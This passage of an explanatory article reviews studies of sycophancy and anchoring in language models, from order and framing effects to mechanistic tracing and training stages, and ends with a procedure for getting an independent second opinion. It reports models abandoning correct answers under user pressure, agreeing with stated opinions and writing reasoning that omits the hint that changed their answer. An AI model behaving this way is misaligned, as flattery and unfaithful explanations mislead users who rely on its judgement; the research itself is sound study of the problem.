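In the main version, the bet was between the user and a friend. The user was right in half of the prompts, and the researchers stated the user's answer first in half of those prompts and half of the rest. An unbiased model would therefore choose the user 50% of the time in either order. The figures below are calculated from the paper's results for the four types of prompt.

| Model | User chosen when stated first | User chosen when stated last | Lean towards the user | Lean towards the last answer |
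|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.8% | 61.5% | +6.1 points | +5.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% | +3.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Mistral Large | 42.5% | 48.0% | −4.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.8% | 44.4% | −6.9 points | +1.3 points |

Gemini would have appeared to favour the user by 11.5 points if the test had always stated the user's answer last, but almost half of that comes from the order. The same model would have shown almost no sycophancy if the user's answer had always come first.

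Ben Natan and Tsur say that the lean towards the user and the lean towards the last answer strengthen each other. Their results are equally consistent with the two effects simply adding together. Testing two orders gives only two numbers, which are enough to estimate the size of each effect but not whether they interact.

Claude and Mistral tended to side against the user in these bets, but not when the researchers removed the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?". Sycophancy in these models may therefore depend on whether agreeing with the user makes someone else lose.

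The small differences in the table are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times with the models set to pick the most probable token, so most repeats add little information. All four models are also well out of date, so the bet is more useful as a test design than as a guide to current chatbots.

### The same rebuttal in a different turn

If Nadia starts with both opinions, she can ask the second chatbot to compare them in a single prompt. More often, the chatbot answers first and she then pastes in the conflicting assessment. Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared these situations in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using reasoning written by other language models as the rebuttal.

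Researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions and kept cases in which two models disagreed. The model under test was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest. In the follow-up version, the user's next message presented the other model's full reasoning as a rebuttal. In the side-by-side version, the researchers put both answers in one prompt and asked which was more accurate.

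| Model | Adopted the rebuttal as a follow-up | Adopted it side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rebuttal more often as a follow-up, though DeepSeek's difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

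The models changed their answers much more often after a follow-up than in the side-by-side comparison, but were only slightly less accurate. On average, they abandoned 45% of their right answers after a follow-up and 31% side by side, but the follow-up also led them to correct more of their wrong answers (66% compared with 56%). If half the original answers were right, accuracy would rise to about 61% with the follow-up and 62% side by side.

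The two versions differ in more than the turn. In the follow-up, the original answer appears as the model's own earlier message, the rebuttal comes from the user, and the request is worded differently. The side-by-side version is also open to position bias, so it needs the swap test.

The wording of a follow-up can matter more than whether the rebuttal comes in a follow-up at all. When the user's message gave the other model's answer without any reasoning and formally asked the models to assess it, they adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user instead wrote "The answer should be C", also without reasoning, they adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up three-quarters of their right answers.

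For a closer comparison, Yao and colleagues placed the same claims before a question in some prompts and sent them after the model had answered in others. They also tested a plain objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions of the models without assistant training already deferred to claims in the prompt, but mostly kept their answers after the plain objection. Every version with that training gave up its answers more often. A test with the assessment in Nadia's opening message therefore can't show how the model would respond if she raised it later.

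### Stated opinions and bare challenges

Nadia could object to the second chatbot's verdict by saying she's fairly confident the plan is sound, or only that she doesn't think the answer is right. Huang and Zhang found that a model's reaction to one kind of objection barely predicts its reaction to the other.

The SycoLens test protocol replays a short conversation with and without the user's objection. A report from October 2026 covers about 760,000 of these replays with eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

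The main test used 240 short moral scenarios. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict than they did in the matched control.

| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable") | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
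| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how far their judgements moved, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.82 between opinions stated with different degrees of confidence and 0.88 between polite challenges of different strengths, but −0.01 between an opinion and a challenge.

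These rankings exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study too late. It changed its original verdict in only two of 24,000 replays, so some current models barely respond to either kind of objection on these scenarios.

The format of a test's final question can make the rankings look more alike. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between opinions and challenges rose to 0.65, partly because the models shifted towards the word "no".

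To detect that shift, the researchers asked both "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?". A model with a steady view should answer "yes" to exactly one of these. Under pressure, answers shifted towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and wording, and towards "yes" in 9. The correlation fell to 0.34 when only questions on which a changed verdict would be a "yes" were counted. A yes-or-no test with only one phrasing can therefore make a preference for answering "yes" or "no" look like a change of mind.

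Huang and Zhang used an arithmetic task to test whether changed answers were better, which moral scenarios can't show. The model had to follow two counters through many steps. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work. After an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, it said it was recalculating, skipped the steps and gave a new wrong number.

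### How undecided the model already was

Huang and Zhang asked each model about every moral scenario 21 times before applying any pressure. They counted a scenario as near-boundary if at least four answers differed from the majority, and compared these scenarios with those on which all 21 answers agreed. An opposing opinion changed verdicts 39.7 percentage points more often on the near-boundary scenarios, and a bare challenge 36.5 points more often.

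For Claude Sonnet 5, the opposing opinion had an effect of 91.7 points on the ten near-boundary scenarios and 17.5 points on those where the model had always given the same answer. The overall effect of 25.5 points is therefore not a good summary of either group.

A model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of items in the test. Suppose a model moves by 10 points on items it is sure about and by 50 on near-boundary items. The same model will score 14 points if it is sure about 90% of the test items, and 30 if it is sure about only half. If the second chatbot is close to undecided about Nadia's van, an average over mostly items it is sure about will understate how much her opinion can move it.

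Testing only the near-boundary items would also be wrong. On most of the 240 scenarios, the three models that opinions moved most had each given the same answer all 21 times, so even a small effect on these scenarios added up to about half of the models' total movement.

Yao and colleagues got a different result with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When an objection named another answer, most of the assistant versions changed high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. Higher confidence makes some models less likely to change an answer, but an experimenter can't assume this is true of every model.

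### Text planted as the model's own answer

Some software stores one model's draft as if the next model had written it. As described earlier, the next model tends to keep a verdict inserted this way when nobody objects, and keeps it more often when a rationale is added. Huang and Zhang found that the rationale helps much less once the user objects. On average, an opposing opinion had only 3.1 points less effect on a verdict with a rationale than on a bare verdict. Text of similar length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument produced much of the same reduction.

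A planted rationale can even make a model look more sycophantic. The figures below are invented and are for a verdict the model would rarely give on its own.

| Planted text (invented figures) | Changed without an objection | Changed after an objection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Verdict and rationale | 25% | 70% | 45 points |

With the rationale, the model changes its answer less often when there is no objection and no more often when there is one, so the difference between the two rates is larger. Huang and Zhang saw this pattern when they planted verdicts that the models rarely chose, so a report should give both rates as well as the difference.

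Detailed working can make a model less likely to change its answer when a user objects, whether or not the working is right. In the arithmetic task, the researchers planted answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn. The user's objections had an effect of 4 to 6 points when the planted text included a correct step-by-step calculation, compared with 17 to 32 points when it gave just the result. A calculation with one false step also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer after a bare challenge, although the model still corrected many of these errors. The effect of correct working did not clearly appear when the researchers tried new versions of the task.

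### Verdicts on earlier items

Suppose the lender's model judges Nadia's loan application after refusing nine others in the same conversation. Those applications have nothing to do with her van, but they are still in the prompt. Judging her application in a new conversation would exclude them, but companies often process many items in one conversation because it is cheaper.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts change later ones. The June 2026 revision covers 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models judged 63 test items by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this code production-ready?" and "Is this comment appropriate?" They saw each item alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with verdicts already filled in. The earlier verdicts were 90% no, 90% yes or evenly split.

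The paper's text contradicts its data on the direction of the effect. Temkit defines a score that is positive when the model moves towards the most common earlier verdict and negative when it moves away. For evenly split histories, the score measures movement towards "no". The table follows this definition, but the discussion treats negative scores as conformity.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
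|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

So all the histories made "yes" more common, even though Temkit writes that both mostly negative and evenly split histories pushed models towards "no". The raw answers support the table. In the paper's most extreme examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five online comments in all ten runs without a history, but accepted them in all ten runs after a mostly negative history. Each comment scored −1.

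The code reviews confirm this. With no history, the probability of "yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and every history tested raised both figures. In other code-review tests with these two models, the average scores were between −0.32 and −0.39. These scores can't be drops in the probability of "yes", which could fall by only about 0.13 or 0.14.

Temkit's headline score of −0.054 averages movement towards "no" in some conditions with movement towards "yes" in others, so it isn't a useful measure of the whole effect. Measuring movement towards "yes" in every condition gives an average rise of about 9 points.

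An evenly split history is the right baseline for measuring the effect of lopsided verdicts, because it also contains earlier items and judgements. Compared with that baseline, mostly negative histories raised the share of "yes" answers by about 1 percentage point, and mostly positive ones lowered it by about 5. So on average, the models were slightly less likely to give the verdict that was more common in the history. If the lender's model behaved the same way, the nine refusals wouldn't make it more likely to refuse Nadia.

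The rise in "yes" answers may come from earlier examples of the standard being applied to other items. Temkit replaced the earlier judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, then tested two models on code. The share of "yes" answers rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 after 50 evenly split judgements. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judgements rather than the length of the conversation.

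Some of the new approvals may have corrected baseline judgements that were too strict. Temkit classed a third of the code samples as clearly good, but GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 when it saw them alone.

Temkit also reports that answers changed 1.52 times as much after mostly negative histories as after mostly positive ones, by an average of 16.9 points compared with 11.1. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so they don't show that the models became more negative.

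Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so one or two might be enough. In a separate test, five extra-negative verdicts had the same effect at the start of a 50-item history, at the end or spread throughout it. This doesn't establish whether their position matters, because the other 45 verdicts were evenly split, and a fully split history had already produced an effect of about the same size in the same two models.

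The model's answers shifted more on items where they were already split, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment. Some of that shift is chance, because Temkit estimated each share from only ten runs.

The model's most common answer with a conversation history differed from its most common answer without one in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. The tested models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

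Temkit also had three models judge the 21 items of each type in one conversation, with the clearly good ones first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit acknowledges that the items got worse as the conversation went on, so this rise would probably have appeared even if earlier answers had no influence. Shuffling the items differently for each run would separate the effect of an item's quality from the effect of its place in the conversation.

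For the lender, a matched control would keep the nine earlier applications and change only their verdicts. Nadia's application would follow nine refusals in some runs, nine approvals in others and a mixture in the rest. The earlier verdicts should be believable, because a model given nine refusals of sound businesses may reasonably infer that the lender is unusually strict. Half the runs should use the question "Should we approve this loan?" and half "Should we refuse this loan?", so that a preference for the word "no" isn't mistaken for a preference for refusing.

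## Looking for the cause inside the model

The second chatbot might score Nadia's plan higher after reading the first chatbot's 7 for several reasons. The number may make similar numbers more likely in the reply. The model may be treating the 7 as evidence about the plan. Or its training may have rewarded agreement, so it moves towards whatever view the prompt contains. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the higher score alone doesn't show which.

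A model asked for its reasons may leave out the real cause of its judgement. Yao and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote reasoning that justified an answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it. Researchers therefore study the model's probabilities and internal calculations. This usually requires an open model, and most of the results below come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

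### Comparing output probabilities

Whether an answer changes depends on how far the pasted text moves the model and on how far ahead the model's own answer was. Yao and colleagues call these the *push* and the *gap*. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ is the suggested answer and $s$ is the suggestion, then

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{P(\hat a)}{P(x)}\qquad\text{push}=\text{gap}-\ln\frac{P(\hat a\mid s)}{P(x\mid s)}$$

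If the second chatbot gives "no" a probability of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, the gap is 1.39. A push of 1 towards "yes" lowers "no" to about 0.6, so the answer is still "no". If "no" had started at 0.6, the gap would have been 0.41, and the same push would have changed the answer to "yes".

Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's answer leads the runner-up and how much a claim in the prompt shifts that lead, in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Assistant training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. The released models therefore changed their answers less often when the prompt contained a claim, although the claim shifted the lead no less. A low flip rate can simply mean that a model started with a larger lead, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

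Much of the effect came from just mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no reason to choose B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

The source also mattered. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, a claim from a professor or the user raised the log-odds by about 1 more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by a further 2.7. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, the difference was between 2 and 4.

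One test shows that these models do more than weigh evidence. When a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" says B, the probability of B should fall, but it rose in every model. The models do take credibility into account, but they also move towards whatever answer the prompt names.

### Dividing the effect among parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, with variations on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. For each question, such as the percentage of UN members that are in the EU, the study calculated the probability a model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, then took the probability-weighted average. Changing the number in the prompt from 10 to 65 raised this average by about 7 percentage points in the typical model. None of the six models had assistant training, so anchoring doesn't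 require preference training.

Valencia-Clavijo then measured how much the number contributed, compared with the rest of the prompt. The method uses the *Banzhaf value*, which originally measured the power of voters. The experimenter runs the prompt with every possible combination of its parts, and averages the difference that adding one part makes. If $N$ is the set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the log-probability of a given reply when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$, the value of part $j$ is

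$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

For example, Nadia's prompt might have three parts: her plan, her question and the first chatbot's score. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the reply "7".

| Other parts in the prompt | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Plan | −3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
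| Question | −3.2 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Plan and question | −2.0 | −1.3 | 0.7 |

The Banzhaf value of the score is the average difference, 1.25, so adding the score multiplies the probability of a "7" by about 3.5 on average. In the complete prompt, adding the score only doubles that probability. The Banzhaf value is higher because three of the four comparisons use prompts that Nadia would never send, such as a score with no question.

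Valencia-Clavijo's prompts had four parts, so only one of the eight comparisons for each number used the complete prompt. In GPT-Neo, the larger number usually raised the expected answer but had a lower average Banzhaf value. These results are compatible because the study averaged the values over all 101 possible answers, and a number can make high answers more likely and low ones less likely without raising that average. Comparing the values for answers near the anchor with those for distant answers would test anchoring better.

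### Tracing a number through the layers

A language model has a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs two prompts that differ in one element, saves the internal values from one run and inserts some of them into the other. Suppose the second chatbot answers no without the assessment and yes with it. If inserting a few values from the run without the assessment changes the yes back to a no, the values they replaced helped carry the assessment's influence.

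*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used this method after measuring anchoring in 11 models. Of its 100 questions, 60 first asked whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, and 40 mentioned an irrelevant number. The models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions. On the 40 with irrelevant numbers, however, any large, consistent change in the answer counted as anchoring, even a change away from the number.

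The patching covered only ten questions and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The internal values at the anchor number and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only before the middle layers, so the paper describes anchoring as shallow. But by then, attention heads may already have copied information about the number to other tokens. The result shows when the number's own position stops affecting the answer, which may be well before the model computes its answer.

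Reasoning can reduce anchoring, but not reliably. The two reasoning models in the study were the least anchored, at 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, was nearly as low at 27%. A closer comparison tested the same model with and without setting a standard for its answer and thinking first. These steps lowered the rate from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen 2.5 7B at about 40%.

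Owusu and colleagues used their slot-machine questions to trace the pathways between components in two Qwen and two Llama models. Testing every pathway by patching would take too long, so they estimated each one's importance mathematically. They then kept the values of the most important pathways from the prompt without a number and replaced all the others with values from the prompt with a number.

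Small sets of pathways restored most of the original preference for the correct answer over the anchor. On a score where 1 means full recovery from very few parts, the best method for pathways reached 0.92 to 0.97, and the equivalent method for whole components reached 0.60 to 0.71. Pathways are much finer units than whole components, which gives them an advantage in this comparison.

The important pathways for anchoring were mostly in the first half of the network in the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models, so the early location does not generalize across models.

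About two-thirds of the top pathways were the same for high and low numbers, and the pathways found for one worked almost as well for the other. Assistant training changed the pathways more than switching between high and low numbers did. With low numbers, the top 5% of pathways in the base version of Qwen restored 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from the assistant version restored only 29% of it. Both base models already showed anchoring, so assistant training altered an existing effect.

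A slot machine's number is not evidence about an unrelated fact, so correct use of evidence can't explain these shifts. The pathways don't show whether the model repeats the number, uses it as a hint, or retrieves similar quantities.

### Tracing an opinion to the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". In a control prompt with no opinion, they swapped the letters of two options, so that the model changed its answer to B because B was now correct.

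The researchers patched the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. In the control, Llama 3.1 8B returned to its old answer letter only when they patched layer 17 or later of its 32 layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reached the last token before the model had selected an answer.

A few attention heads carried most of this signal in Llama. Patching four of them cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

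These heads weren't simply copying the user's words. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, eight of Llama's ten most important heads stayed the same. None of the ten behaved like the heads that models use to repeat earlier text. Moving a head's output into an unrelated question had little effect, which suggests that the output points to an option in its own prompt and doesn't contain the answer.

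This rules out word-for-word copying as the full explanation for following a stated opinion, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Every opinion in these tests endorsed an answer, so the result doesn't contradict the large effect of mentioning an answer without endorsing it. The same heads might also respond to an option that the prompt only names.

The heads involved also depend on how the user objects. Eight of the ten were again the same when the user proposed a different answer after the model's reply, compared with four when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Some of the heads specific to the "Are you sure?" challenge contained information about the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise found that the heads most closely linked to giving in in Gemma 3 focused on the later part of the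 conversation, including the user's disagreement.

Nadia's pasted assessment includes a verdict, so it probably works more like a stated opinion than a bare challenge, even if she pastes it after the second chatbot has replied.

### Whether anchoring and sycophancy share components

None of these studies traces the effects of an irrelevant number and a user's opinion through the same model on the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, both effects depend partly on the first half of the network, but the layers before the model settles on an answer contain 544 attention heads, so the two effects could easily depend on different heads.

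Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue in five model families. For each cue, they averaged a model's internal values separately for the questions where it followed the cue and those where it did not. The difference between the two averages is a *direction*, a pattern of values that researchers can add to or subtract from the model's internal values.

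Subtracting the direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused, while subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%. One cue was a user's suggested answer. Another was a false answer inserted as the model's own earlier turn, which resembles anchoring on a previous verdict. These two cues had different directions, which were opposed in Llama. Across all the cues, the directions overlapped most in Qwen, and the overlap was not significant in Llama or OLMo.

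Finding the same attention heads in two tests wouldn't prove that the results share a cause. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that many of the same heads mattered for both sycophancy and lying in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that these heads probably track whether a statement is true, because they were found by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

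The evidence therefore suggests that no single mechanism explains the effects of every kind of misleading cue, but numerical anchoring and sycophancy may still share some components. To test this, an experimenter could switch off the heads that carry opinions and repeat the slot-machine test. If the number still moved the answer as much as before, those heads wouldn't be necessary for anchoring.

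### Whether preference training is the cause

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example replies. In *preference training*, it learns to favour the kind of reply that a person or another model preferred when comparing two. The common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them. Yao and colleagues note that Sharma's team found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose.

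Preference training can't be the original cause of deference to claims in a prompt, because the base models already deferred to them. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's claim and an unreliable stranger's, in each base model and its released version on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion in the pair had the larger effect in both versions.

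The greater tendency to give in to a bare challenge appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model lines, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage. The tests checked whether the models gave up correct answers after rebuttals, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered or went easy on the user when giving advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral for opinions.

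| Test and model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
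| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, a later stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems increased agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, much more than preference training did.

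But preference training can have a large effect on some tests. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers when challenged before preference training and 32% after it. The two studies used the same model but different rebuttals. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, and the model often gave in to them even before preference training.

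Among the roughly 260,000 pairs of replies used to train OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in, so examples that rewarded agreement weren't the cause. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge, and OLMo seems to have picked up this tendency from replies on other subjects.

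To test this, Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on only these pairs, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the rate fell to 0.6%. Preference training can therefore create or remove this behaviour, depending on which models wrote the preferred replies.

Gupta and colleagues give assistant training a larger role than Yao and colleagues do. In Gupta's study, four of the five base models changed a correct answer to the suggested one less than 5% as many times as their assistant versions did. These counts include only questions that the model got right without the cue. A base model that handles the prompt format badly would therefore have fewer correct answers to change. But Yao and colleagues found that the format neither created nor removed the effect in their models, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

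Chen and colleagues' patching suggests that assistant training strengthens something already present in the base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B were also among the top ten in its base version. The assistant's ten heads had an effect more than twice as large as in the base model, while the heads that select the answer had barely changed.

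These studies rule out preference training as the only cause of sycophancy in the models tested. They suggest that every training stage contributes, in proportions that depend on the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning came from leading models that had already gone through preference training, so preference training may also have an indirect effect that none of these studies can measure.

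### Small models and single-letter answers

The patching results and the comparisons of preference training all come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Yao and colleagues also ran their probability tests on Llama 3.1 70B and on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Claims shifted these larger models' probabilities too, and assistant training again made the models more confident in their answers. The developers of the leading commercial chatbots don't release the internal values that patching requires, so outside researchers can't repeat the patching experiments on those chatbots.

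Most of the internal tests also examine a model as it picks an answer letter, before it has written any reasoning. Nadia's second chatbot may write several paragraphs about her plan before it gives a score, and the first chatbot's score of 7 could affect any of those paragraphs.

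## Getting a more independent second opinion

The experiments described so far suggest a procedure for getting a second opinion that depends less on the first. The table lists its seven steps in order, with the basis for each. None of the studies tests all seven together.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the model must see the pasted text at all | Reasoning, plus tests of judges that lacked material they needed |
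| 2 | Get the model's own answer from the original material, in a fresh context | Strong tests for the material, weak ones for the fresh context |
| 3 | Remove scores, verdicts and author names | Tests |
| 4 | Ask a neutral question | Tests on users' opinions, but not on pasted AI text |
| 5 | Supply the strongest opposing case | Mostly reasoning |
| 6 | Swap the order and ask again | Tests |
| 7 | Compare the answers before and after | Reasoning |

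### When the model needs the text

If Nadia wants to know whether her plan is sound, she can give the second chatbot the plan without the first chatbot's assessment, so the assessment can't influence the answer. This is the only complete remedy, since warnings and instructions to ignore pasted text mostly failed in the experiments described earlier.

Sometimes the second chatbot should see the first chatbot's assessment. If Nadia wants to know whether the assessment is any good, the second chatbot has to read it. The assessment may also contain facts that the plan lacks. For example, the first chatbot may have searched the web and found that the nearest repair shop has closed. A second chatbot that saw only the plan would judge it independently, but without knowing about the closure.

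Kumar and colleagues measured how missing background material affects a model's accuracy on factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly with none of the background material, 78% and 81% with half of it, and 93% and 95% with all of it. Irrelevant material lowered both models' accuracy to about 20%.

Advice from an uninformed judge can also make answers worse. In another test, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%.

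Nadia can often avoid the choice by separating the facts from the verdict. She could copy the news about the repair shop into her plan, check it, and leave out the rest of the assessment. No study has tested this exact step, and her choice of facts could be slanted. If the pasted text is a long research report with too many facts to separate, she should get the model's own answer first and then show it the whole report. The final answer won't be independent, but she can compare it with the first to see how much the report changed it.

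### The model's own answer

Nadia next opens a new chat with memory and personalisation switched off, attaches the plan and asks for a verdict. Attaching the plan matters most, because in Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges without the source material did little better than guessing.

The evidence for using a new chat is weaker. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Claude then reviewed each piece both in the conversation that produced it and in a new session that contained only the piece. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed the pieces. Song ran ten versions of the review, with 90 sessions each.

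Song scored the reviews by *F1*, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its reported errors that match planted ones. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the same session, a difference that wasn't significant. When asked to check again in the same conversation, Claude scored 21.7%, significantly worse than in a fresh session.

The comparison between sessions has two weaknesses. Claude could see the original request in the old conversation but not in the new one, so both the session and Claude's access to the request changed. The records of Claude's own reviews are also unverified. They contain no raw output, because another Claude session copied the results into files. For one run of same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run.

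Song's old conversations also had no user hoping for a particular verdict, whereas Nadia's may contain her enthusiasm and the first chatbot's score, both of which can change a model's answer. Starting a fresh context takes her almost no effort, so it is still a sensible precaution.

### Choosing the second model

Mixing models gave the clearest gain in Song's experiment. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only 1.3 percentage points.

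GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, though. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, which wasn't a significant difference. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

The headline figures also come from the first of three runs, in which Claude did best. Across all three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English but the answer key was in Korean, so the automatic matching may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

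Ability clearly matters among weaker reviewers. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
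| None | 52% | – | – | 668 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 58% | 85% | 35% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 56% | 2% | 3,511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 4% | 0% | 1,353 |

As the reviewer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b produced the only significant gain over no review, although its lead over self-review wasn't significant. Reviewing its own work, Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, doubled the cost without changing anything.

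Tanveer attributes these differences to the reviewers' ability, but the reviewers also came from different companies. The two studies support choosing a capable model from another company, but they don't show whether the model's ability or its being from another company matters more. For Nadia, the extra model is more useful for finding problems than as another vote. The error correlations showed that agreement between two companies' models adds little evidence, but finding a single new problem, such as the missing insurance, can make the extra review worthwhile.

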